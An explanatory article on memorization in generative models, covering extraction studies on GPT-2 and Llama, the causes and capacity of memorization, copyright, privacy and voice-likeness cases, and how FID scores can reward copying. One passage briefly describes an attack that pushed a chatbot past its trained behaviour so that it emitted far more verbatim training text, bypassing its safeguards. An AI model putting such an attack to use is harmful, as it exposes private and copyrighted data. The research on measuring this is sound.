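# Memorization of training data in generative models, and why quality and safety scores miss it

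## How generative models come to reproduce their training data

Generative models are computer programs trained on large collections of existing examples to produce text, images, sound or video. Most of their output does not closely match anything in the training data, but they sometimes reproduce a newspaper paragraph, a photograph, a few bars of a song or a stranger's phone number almost exactly. Researchers call the property behind this copying memorization. It raises questions of copyright and privacy, and it also makes testing less reliable, because copied text is usually fluent and copied photographs look realistic, so a model can score well by copying.

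### How the models produce an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token of the user's text (the prompt) into an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained network assigns to an item so that similar items get similar lists. It passes these lists through the layers of a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numbers set by training, called weights or parameters. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token, the program adds it to the prompt, and the calculation runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Other rules draw at random according to the probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different texts.

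Training a language model raises the probability it assigns to each next token in the training text. Training does this by minimizing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the best possible solution to this task is to memorize which token follows every sequence in the training set. Real models fall well short of that, partly because the data far exceed what the weights can hold, and partly because learning a pattern common to a million texts lowers the loss more than memorizing any one text.

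To train a diffusion image model, a program mixes a known amount of random noise into a picture and has the network predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. With a finite set of training pictures, a network with the lowest possible loss would turn any starting noise into a copy of a training picture. Image models produce new pictures because their networks only approximate this lowest-loss solution.

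Text-to-speech models commonly use one network to convert text into a spectrogram (a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time) or a string of audio tokens, and a second network to turn the result into a sound wave. An embedding of the speaker, often computed from a few seconds of recorded speech, determines the voice. Training rewards output that is close to the real recording of the same sentence. The weights therefore encode how particular people sound, and a generated voice may be recognizable as someone in the training data even when it repeats no recording. This is called identity leakage, and the term also applies to generated faces.

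### Memorization, reconstruction, regurgitation, extraction

Much of the argument about copying arises because people use "memorized" loosely. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) distinguish four terms by how the copy is discovered.

A model has memorized a training item if someone could recover a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that item from the model's weights, even if no one ever does. Similarly, the Google Books database holds complete scans of books, even though readers see only snippets and Google withholds one page in ten from view altogether.

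Reconstruction covers any means of extracting the copy from the model, including means that ordinary users don't have. In their GPT-2 study, for example, Carlini and colleagues found that greedy decoding often failed on long passages, so they searched among many candidate continuations and recovered an entire 1,450-line source-code file.

Regurgitation happens when a model outputs a near-exact copy of its training data, whether or not the copy is wanted. OpenAI published 1,000 sample texts from GPT-3, and at least one contained a memorized training example, though no one was trying to elicit one when generating the samples.

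Extraction means deliberately getting a model to regurgitate its training data. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into the image model Stable Diffusion and got back a slightly grainy copy of a photograph from its training set.

Every extraction is thus a regurgitation, and every regurgitation is evidence of memorization, but the inference does not run the other way. A model can memorize a great deal that nobody has extracted. The definitions also leave out things that people might take for copying. Cooper and Grimmelmann show generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford: the character is unmistakable, but no such picture existed to copy, so the images are not memorization in this sense, whatever copyright law makes of them. Nor does a near-exact copy have to be of anything protected. An alphabetical list of the fifty US states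 is regurgitation too. (Whether weights that hold a work are themselves a "copy" in law is a separate question.)

### The extraction from GPT-2

For some years, the usual view was that large language models memorized very little, because researchers associated memorization with overfitting. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on data held out of training for testing, and large models showed almost no such gap.

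*The Secret Sharer* (2018) gave early signs that memorization does not depend on overtraining. It used canaries, which are artificial items planted in the training data to test whether a model later recalls them. Models began memorizing the canaries early in training, well before any overtraining, and the standard remedies for overfitting did not prevent it.

A study by Carlini and colleagues, released in December 2020 and presented at a security conference in 2021, changed minds about memorization. It tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, whose loss was only about 10% lower on training text than on test text. The researchers generated 200,000 texts with one sampling method alone, then looked for copies of training data among all their samples. High probability by itself was a poor guide, because dull and repetitive text is also probable.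 It worked better to compare the model's probability for a passage with how well an ordinary file compressor could shrink it. If GPT-2 gave the passage high probability but the compressor found little pattern in it, the passage had most likely been in the training data.

They picked 1,800 candidates in this way, using 18 combinations of sampling and ranking methods, then searched the web for each one and had OpenAI check them against the training set. This confirmed 604 distinct memorized examples. In the best combination, 67 of 100 candidates were memorized. Much of the memorized text was news, software licences and log files, but 16 examples contained the contact details of private individuals. Some of the content had since disappeared from the web. Nine of the random-looking strings each came from a single document. One of these, 87 characters long, occurred only ten times in the whole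 training set.

Averages had hidden this memorization, because a model can perform almost the same on training text and new text overall and still have memorized particular passages word for word.

### Why some items stick

Repetition in the training data is the best-documented cause of memorization. The GPT-2 team studied a training document that contained a long list of Reddit links, some repeated many times. Of the links they report, the largest GPT-2 model reproduced every one that occurred 33 times or more and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that, across the whole training set of the GPT-Neo models, memorization rose steadily, roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Removing duplicates reduces memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao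 and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which a model trained on unfiltered data generated ten times as much memorized text as one trained on deduplicated data.

Newer measurements show the same pattern, with large differences between models. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports how often open models continued a 50-token opening from their training data with the true next 50 tokens.

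| Model | 1 copy in the training data | 2–9 copies | 10 or more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.9% (938 prompts) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| OLMo 3 | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

The 48.5% figure comes from only 26 prompts, so its exact value means little. But repetition alone does not easily explain the gap between the two models in the last column.

Experiments at OpenAI help to explain why duplicate counts alone are not enough to predict memorization. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models (gave finished models some further training) on canaries, which were emails that each contained a secret four-digit code. When the input already showed the code, the model could get the answer right by copying it, and even after heavy repetition it could not produce the code once the input no longer showed it. When the input hid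 the code, the model had to produce it from the surrounding text, and later recall could become reliable. A canary that appeared very late in training could also leave a stronger trace than one repeated many more times earlier on. Canaries that appeared only twice left a detectable trace if the same run also contained heavily repeated canaries, but none if every canary appeared twice. These results concern fine-tuning, and initial training may differ. Duplicate counts are still useful for predicting memorization in fine-tuning. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), duplicate counts combined with features of the text predicted memorization of chat logs and Enron emails better than signals from the model's loss and gradients did.

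Model size is the second main cause of memorization. Within the GPT-Neo family, a tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of test passages that the model completed word for word. Most of this difference came from memorization rather than better guessing. Carlini and colleagues tested this by giving the openings of the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had learned from a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and GPT-2's share did not grow with model size.

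Longer prompts draw out more of the text a model has memorized, although they don't change its weights. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. The researchers deliberately loaded the sample with duplicated text, so neither figure is an estimate for the training data as a whole.

### Rare items and the long tail

If repetition were the whole story, developers could delete the duplicates and be done. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a reason to doubt it. The setting is classification, where a model learns to attach labels to examples. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the model gets it right only because that very example was in the training data:

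memorization of example *i* = P(correct on *i*, trained with *i*) − P(correct on *i*, trained without *i*)

Suppose a training set of bird photographs contains exactly one picture of an unusual bird. The bird may belong to a rare species, in which case more pictures of that species will appear in use and the example is worth learning. Or it may be an oddity that will never recur, in which case learning it gains nothing. No learning method can tell which from one example. In data with a "long tail", where rare kinds are individually scarce but together make up a large share of the data, a method that ignores one-off examples will make many avoidable errors. To be accurate, a method has to memorize them all, including the useless ones.

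Under Feldman's theorem, a learner's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus a fixed amount for every one-off training example that it gets wrong. That amount depends only on how the frequencies of the different kinds of example are spread. Suppose 50,000 samples are drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on). About 17% of the samples are then the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, when the best achievable error is around 15%.

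Feldman and Zhang then tested the idea on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). The networks had memorized outliers and mislabelled pictures, but also training examples that clearly improved their accuracy on similar-looking test pictures. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare items can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

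This result applies only partly to copied text. A label among ten classes contains about three bits of information, while a random 87-character string contains hundreds, and nothing in the theorem requires a model to store a rare passage word for word. That may be why a model can memorize a label after one exposure but usually needs several to memorize a passage verbatim. But for text too, if some memorization improves accuracy, suppressing all of it will reduce accuracy, mostly on rare cases.

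### How much a model can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the total amount of information a model can memorize. This is hard to measure with ordinary text, because a model may complete a sentence correctly by knowing English rather than by remembering the sentence. So they trained small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of random tokens. These strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

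This way of measuring memorization comes from data compression. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. A model that has stored a string gives it high probability, and a probable string has a short code (its length in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability). The number of bits stored is therefore the dataset's information content minus its code length under the trained model. As the dataset grew, the models at first stored everything, then the number of bits stored levelled off at a maximum, which is the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 of the strings.

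Across models, the plateau was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on capacity because training may not find the best way to store the data.

Other methods give different estimates. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained models on invented facts and found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the approach of Morris and colleagues, but with random labels instead of random strings, and got about 0.8. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on what the model has to store and how training presents it. The finding that capacity grows in proportion to parameter count is more robust than any one of these estimates.

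Even at the highest estimate, 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store only 3.6 gigabytes, if the rate holds so far above the sizes tested. One well-known model of that size learned from about 7 terabytes of text, nearly two thousand times as much, so it could not have stored all of it. But 3.6 gigabytes is still enough for the plain text of several thousand novels. On real text without duplicates, the same team found that their small models reproduced less of the training data as it grew, until they completed training passages no more often than passages they had never trained on.

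### Held in the weights, rarely in the output

The amount of copying a tester finds depends heavily on how they prompt the model. When prompted with "3.14159", GPT-2 produces the first 25 digits of pi, but with "pi is 3.14159" it produces the first 799. The GPT-2 team had also found 273 memorized passages by prompting the model with snippets of web text. The model did not reliably reproduce any of these passages from the same snippet, but it did so for nearly all of them when the prompt contained all the text that had led up to the passage.

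Testers use the generation probability, which is the probability that a model produces a given output from a given prompt. For text, it is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens, so it shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model produces the passage about once in 200 tries. If each has a probability of 0.29, the product is about 10⁻²⁷, and sampling will practically never produce the passage. Yet 0.29 per token may be far higher than the probability that a model that had never trained on the passage would assign.

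Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that this situation occurs in practice. They scored passages from books with Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B and compared them with similar text from outside its training data. For some books, even a generation probability of 10⁻²⁷ was higher than ordinary predictability could explain. They therefore call a passage "extractable" only if there is evidence that the model memorized it and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

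Safeguards such as output filters, or training a chatbot to decline requests, can stop copies from reaching users while leaving the model's weights largely unchanged. Xiong and colleagues describe an attack that pushed a chatbot out of its trained conversational behaviour and made it emit up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as it did under typical queries. The absence of copies in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence about what a model has memorized.

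### The vocabulary of a test

Suppose a tester suspects that a model has memorized a novel. A book that was in the training data is called a member, and any other book is a non-member. Some sentences are easy to guess, so a model may be able to continue the novel without having memorized it. The tester therefore needs matched controls, which are non-members that resemble the novel in source, format and length and are scored the same way. The controls show the false-positive rate, which is how often the test reports memorization for an item that was never in the training data. If the test finds copied passages, their coverage is the share of the book they make up.

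Generated images and sounds seldom match training data exactly, so testers often compare embeddings instead. They usually measure cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embedding vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Developers usually report quality and safety scores rather than any of these measures. Quality scores rate how realistic, accurate or well-liked a model's outputs are. Safety scores, such as the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests, inform the decision to release it.

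Membership inference is narrower than extraction because it only tries to guess from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data. The simplest test checks whether the model's loss on the item falls below some cutoff. Morris and colleagues report cases where this test scored 0.97 out of 1 even though no passage could be extracted. The test becomes less accurate as the training set grows. They estimate that today's language models train on so much text per parameter that the test does no better than chance on an average item.

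## Deciding what counts as a copy

Before looking for memorized material, a tester has to choose a unit and a tolerance. The unit is what must reappear in the output, such as a passage, a tune or a person's face. The tolerance is how far the output can differ from the original and still count as a copy. Two careful tests of the same model can produce opposite results because the testers made different choices, and the right choice depends on the purpose of the test.

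### Six units

| Unit | What can change | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Exact passage | Nothing | Every token |
| Near-exact passage | Spelling, punctuation, a few words | The run of the text |
| Picture | Size, compression, slight noise | The composition and its details |
| Melody | Key, tempo, instrument, singer | The steps between notes, and the rhythm |
| Private detail | Wording and layout | The detail itself, and whom it concerns |
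| Face or voice | Everything the person does or says | Whether people recognize the person |

The simplest unit for text is an exact run of tokens, often 50. Exact matches are easy to compute, and a model seldom produces one by chance unless the text is formulaic, but the test misses obvious copies. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe an experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, generated nearly the whole 304-page book. The output was a 99.2% match to the reference text. Most of the differences were formatting or American usage, such as "mom" where the British edition has "mum", which interrupts an exact match each time it occurs. They also report that many outputs that appear to be failures to extract a passage are near-exact copies of it.

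Looser matching catches these copies but also catches coincidental matches. News publishers suing OpenAI in New York faced this problem when they had to show which of their articles were in the company's datasets. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, The New York Times and the Daily News group seek judgment only on articles that meet two conditions: 80% of the article's three-word sequences also appear in OpenAI's copy, and the two texts share a run of 16 words. They remove quoted material before comparing the texts. The 80% threshold allows for edits, and the 16-word run helps exclude separate reports of the same event that share only stock phrases. A tester could apply the same kind of rule to a model's outputs instead of its training data.

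Private details need a different approach. A phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens, so a test designed for long passages will miss it. A suitable test would ignore added spaces but not a changed digit, which makes it somebody else's number. A correct number with no name attached may reveal little, so the test should check whether the output links the number to the person.

Generative models seldom reproduce images or melodies exactly. The photograph that researchers extracted from Stable Diffusion in 2023 was slightly grainy, so a test for identical pixels would have missed it. A melody remains the same when a different singer performs it in another key, even though the sound wave is very different from the original.

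A model can reproduce a person's face or voice without copying any particular training item. Suppose a text-to-speech model has learned from a narrator's audiobooks. A user types a sentence that the narrator never read aloud, and the model speaks it in a voice that the narrator's friends recognize. No part of the clip matches a training recording, so the clip passes a test for copied recordings but fails a test for identity leakage. If the user had typed the first page of a novel instead, a text comparison would find a copied passage, but this wouldn't be evidence that the model had memorized it, because the user supplied the words.

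### What copyright protects

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, notes or images, but not facts or ideas. It covers looser resemblances than any test for near-exact matches would catch. American courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, and a summary can be similar enough.

In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan refused to dismiss authors' claims over ChatGPT's outputs, which included summaries of George R. R. Martin's novels. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) quotes the judge's view that one summary conveyed the feel of the original "by parroting the plot, characters, and themes". The ruling did not decide whether the summaries infringe. In the news publishers' case the same judge held that works that share only facts and ideas are not substantially similar.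 A summary of a novel may therefore infringe where a summary of a news report does not. A memorization test would find nothing in either, so a clean result does not rule out infringement.

The harder legal question is whether the weights themselves are a copy. If they are, the model infringes unless a legal defense applies, even if no user sees the work. Everyone who downloads an open model would also be making another copy, and plaintiffs could ask a court to order the model's destruction.

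Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to decide whether a model counts as a copy of a work by asking how easily the work can be extracted from it. Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object that holds a work in a form stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. The form of storage doesn't matter, since a film saved as ones and zeros is still a copy. Being unable to identify the weights that hold a book is therefore not a defence in itself. But the model must hold the work in some lasting form, and a mere possibility of generating it is not enough.

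Llama 3.1 70B trained on both the first *Harry Potter* book and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, but it responds very differently to prompts from each. Throughout the *Harry Potter* book, it gives the correct next 50 tokens a probability above 95%, and the same short prompt produces the same book each time. A court would probably call that a copy, or something close enough. When researchers prompted the model with the opening sentences of *Sandman Slim*, it wrote new prose about the same characters. On current evidence, they see no copy of that book in the model in any meaningful legal sense.

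Some works fall between these cases, appearing only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper doubt that the model would legally count as containing a copy of such a work. If 999 of 1,000 outputs are something else, nobody would say that those texts were already in the model, and it is hard to treat the remaining one differently. They compare the weights to a set of ingredients. Microsoft Word can also produce any novel, but only if someone types it in.

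The Word comparison proves less than it seems to, and Lemley and Cooper give much of the reason themselves. A memorized passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each of the other outputs has a probability of one in 100 million. That gap came from training on the passage, and Word has nothing like it. Moreover, a search procedure that looks for the most probable continuation will often return the one-in-1,000 passage at the first attempt. Whether a work is "straightforward to extract" thus depends partly on the extraction method, which the tester should report along with the prompts and the number of attempts. (How many attempts are realistic is a matter for the threshold.)

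Their conclusion is a tentative prediction, and they would prefer a rule based only on outputs. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though not at the time of publication. The US Copyright Office goes further than they do and treats anything the weights contain as a fixed copy. Even a copy in the weights might not lead to liability. A court could find it trivial if users can't practically access it, or hold that it is fair use, the American defence for certain unlicensed uses.

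### Munich and London

Two European courts reached the question within a week of each other in November 2025, and came down on opposite sides.

In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests. On 11 November the regional court largely ruled for GEMA. The judges found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this memorization was itself a reproduction under copyright law. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* adds that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

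The Munich court counted lyrics as copied if their original elements were still recognizable, even though ChatGPT had garbled some of them. It also held that OpenAI could not pass responsibility to its users. According to the court's press release, which Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* relays, the company chose the training data, ran the models and was answerable for what they had memorized, while the prompts were simple. A tester following this reasoning would use simple prompts and count altered but recognizable text as a copy.

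OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and the case summary lists the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The EU's highest court may settle part of the question first, in a Hungarian case about Google's chatbot Gemini. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to that court has suggested Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, but the judges do not have to follow that advice.

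The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, which its developer, Stability AI, had trained partly on photographs from the picture agency Getty Images. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that this left a claim of secondary infringement, namely that Stability AI had imported an infringing copy, the model, into the country and distributed it there.

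On 4 November Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an "article" under the relevant law. But she held that a model cannot be an infringing copy if it has never contained or reproduced a protected work, and that Stable Diffusion had never done either, as Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* reports.

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. GEMA showed the court near-identical outputs, while Getty, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law*, seems to have been unable to show any. The legal questions also differed, since the German judges were deciding whether memorization is a reproduction and the English judge was interpreting a rule about imported articles. Still, the English judge's statement that Stable Diffusion stores no works is hard to reconcile with the photograph extracted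 from the model in 2023. The statement is best read as a finding on the evidence in that trial, and is of little use as a general description of image models.

Getty has permission to appeal. It argues that a model can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody ever made an actual copy inside it (Tobitt, 2025). The dispute moved to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty's reading prevails, a memorization test could become irrelevant to this kind of claim in England, because liability would depend on how the developer made the model.

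### The New York cases

American courts have not yet decided whether weights can be a copy. The largest body of evidence is in the consolidated lawsuits by news publishers and authors against OpenAI, which are also before Judge Stein. OpenAI, its partner Microsoft and the plaintiffs asked for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) in September 2026. The judge had not ruled by early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

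The filings show how much a result depends on what the tester counts as a copy. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim regurgitations, or 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates in their own searches. The longest passages the brief mentions are 29 and 43 words, which is roughly 40 and just under 60 tokens at about four tokens for every three words. A test requiring 50 matching tokens would therefore have missed most or all of the 24.

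These figures come from ordinary use with OpenAI's safeguards in place, so they reflect what readers receive, not everything stored in the weights. The publishers' experts tried to extract copies with more than 250 million prompts, including some to models that OpenAI has never released. According to OpenAI, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles and, on average, less than 4.4% of the text of each of those articles.

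OpenAI presents this as a small yield from extreme effort. But the Times alone is suing over some six million articles, and 2.6% of six million is more than 150,000, so a share of text that seems negligible could correspond to a substantial number of works. The conversation logs can also understate copying, because a regurgitation filter hides what the model would otherwise have produced. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs from before it introduced its filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

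The two sides also disagree about the unit of copying. In its brief against the authors, OpenAI (2026) argues that training extracts general patterns of language and that the model "does not store any particular excerpt". This fairly describes how training usually affects one passage among billions, but it is too strong as a universal claim, since the publishers' experts did extract excerpts.

Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026) looks beyond copied passages, arguing that training encoded the plaintiffs' word choice, syntax, turns of phrase and characters into the model, which can now produce competing books. A test for near-exact copying could not confirm or refute that. Much of the plaintiffs' case would survive even if the models never repeated a line, because they also object to the copies OpenAI made when it collected and trained on their work. OpenAI answers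 that such copying is fair use because the purpose was new, nobody owns facts, and the plaintiffs' markets have not suffered. The US government has filed in support of that defence.

### Personal data

Under European data-protection law, a model is anonymous if no one can learn anything about an identifiable person from it. Neither the exact wording nor who owns the text matters. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to an anonymous model itself, but whoever runs a model that is not anonymous needs a legal basis for doing so and has to respect people's rights over their data.

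In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out a test for anonymity in its *Opinion 28/2024*. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract training data about individuals directly from the model and that a user would obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both assessments must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

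This test is stricter than the one Lemley and Cooper expect for copyright. It can apply to a single fact about one person, and the developer has to document why the risk is insignificant, including how well the model resisted known attacks. A novel that a model reproduces once in 1,000 attempts may not count as a copy under American law, but the same rate for a home address would be hard to call an insignificant risk in a service that answers millions of questions. Accidental disclosure also counts, so testers need to use ordinary prompts as well as hostile ones.

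Developers can argue that a language model stores no personal data, and at least one regulator has taken that position. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority reasoned that a model's weights hold only fragments and statistical relations between them, and that the law applies to the outputs. The Board left regulators to decide case by case, so a developer with good evidence can still show that a model is anonymous. But it ruled out that status for models built to supply personal data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

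### Voices and likenesses

Copyright does little to help the narrator in the earlier example. In the United States, copyright in a sound recording covers only the actual recorded sounds, so others may imitate them, however closely, without infringing it. A publisher or record label also often owns that copyright. The right to control the commercial use of a person's voice or face belongs to that person, whoever owns the recording, and it can cover words the person never spoke.

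In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a federal court in New York treated copyright in a recording separately from a speaker's rights in their voice. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage had recorded scripts for clients they met on a freelance website. They say that the clients promised limited uses such as research, and that the company Lovo then sold synthetic versions of their voices under invented names. In July 2025, Judge Paul Oetken ruled only on which claims could go forward. He dismissed the claim that the synthetic voices infringed copyright in the recordings, because new speech that merely sounds like a recording does not copy it. He allowed a narrower copyright claim over Lovo's use of actual recordings, and claims under New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbids the use of a person's voice in advertising or trade without written consent.

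Newer statutes make recognition the explicit test. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a voice that is readily identifiable as a particular person's, whether the voice is real or simulated. It can also apply to people who distribute a tool whose main purpose is to produce such voices or likenesses without permission. California's 2024 law on contracts for digital replicas of performers uses a similar standard of identifiability. A New York law signed in December 2025 applies instead to synthetic performers, defined as figures not recognizable as any real performer, and requires advertisers to disclose them.

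Performers want these rights because a convincing replica can take work from them without copying any of their recordings. Developers and free-speech advocates reply that many people sound alike, and that broad rights over a voice could catch parody or a chance resemblance. For the same reason, "sounds like the narrator" is too loose a tolerance if listeners would say the same of many strangers, so the tester has to find out how often they do. A developer that has licensed every audiobook in its training data may still need the narrators' consent to offer their voices.

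## Why quality scores can reward copying

Developers usually judge a generative model by quality scores, most of which compare its outputs with real examples. When those examples are the training data, a model that copies them gets a near-perfect score. A model that copies its training data can also get the best score when the comparison uses other real examples. The clearest case is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the standard score for image generators for nearly a decade.

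### How the Fréchet Inception Distance works

FID compares two collections of images as wholes, never one image with another. The tester first runs a set of real images through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories, and takes the embedding of each image, which is a list of 2,048 numbers. Next comes a summary of the whole set: the mean of each number, and a covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. The tester then does the same for the generated images, usually 50,000 of them, and measures how far apart the two summaries are:

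FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance of the real images, m₂ and C₂ are those of the generated images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better, and a model whose images have the same mean and covariance as the real ones scores 0. The formula does not measure whether any generated image is new.

The arithmetic is easier to follow if each embedding is a single number. The covariances then become the squares of the two spreads (standard deviations) s₁ and s₂, and the formula reduces to

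FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Suppose the real data have mean 0 and spread 1. One model produces original outputs with mean 0.1 and spread 0.9, so its distance from the real data is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A second model only outputs training points picked at random. Its mean and spread match those of the training data, so its distance is close to 0 and it gets the better score.

Using unseen data as the reference helps little in this example. The copier's mean and spread are then off only by the sampling error in its training points, which adds about 1.5/n to its distance when it has memorized n points and the reference set is very large. With only 150 memorized points, that is 0.01, half the original model's distance.

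### What copying earns on real images

*Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) compared the FID of a generative adversarial network (GAN) with that of replaying the training set. A GAN is a generator trained against a second network that separates real images from generated ones. Lower FID is better, and the GAN scored 38.6 against both training and test images. Replaying the training set scored 0.51 against training images and 5.63 against test images, better than the GAN in both cases.

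That GAN was weak by later standards, but better models did not remove the problem. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) considers a "copycat" that outputs only training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures. The usual protocol gives it a perfect FID of 0. Even when scored against test images instead of training images, with a newer network in place of Inception, the copycat beat the best real models of the time.

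Gulrajani and colleagues explain that a score based on a small sample of outputs can't distinguish a model with endless variety from one that cycles through a large fixed collection, because the sample will contain few repeats either way. They therefore trained a new network to tell a model's outputs from real images, using up to about ten million examples, and based the score on how well it succeeded. Against test images, the GAN scored 12.9 and replaying training images scored 14.7 (lower is better), so the GAN finally won. Against training images, replaying still won easily. A score that penalizes copying thus needs both a large sample of outputs and unseen reference images.

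FID sometimes fails to detect memorization. In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) took photographs of faces and searched for the input that made a generator reproduce each one as closely as possible. For a model trained on 128 faces, the typical error was about 33 times smaller for training faces than for unseen ones, which is strong evidence of memorization, but FID did not detect it.

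Current practice can reward copying because researchers compute FID against the training images on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs and the usual benchmark. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for 50,000 real photographs from outside the training set. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower, so by this measure their images are better than real photographs. In a preference study, however, people chose the real photographs more often than the best generator's images.

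A generator can also score below 1.68 without copying. Yang and colleagues lowered one generator's score to 0.72 by training it further to minimize the distance, and that extra training used only the means and covariances of the real images, not the images themselves. They propose a more robust score that uses six networks instead of one. For each network, it divides the generated images' distance from the training set by the distance of unseen real photographs, and then it averages the six ratios. Real photographs score 1 by definition, and the best generator at the standard image size scored 1.89. This score detects generators that exploit Inception's weaknesses, but a model that replayed its training images would score close to 0, which is better than real photographs.

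FID does not always reward copying. In an experiment in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a diffusion model was trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures, and FID compared its outputs with all 60,000. FID improved until the model began to reproduce training pictures, then got steadily worse as the outputs lost variety. Stopping at the best score would have ended training before the copying began. This was probably because nearly three-quarters of the reference pictures were new to the model, and its outputs already matched them better than copies of the training pictures would have. If the reference had been the 16,384 training pictures, FID would have rewarded copying to the end.

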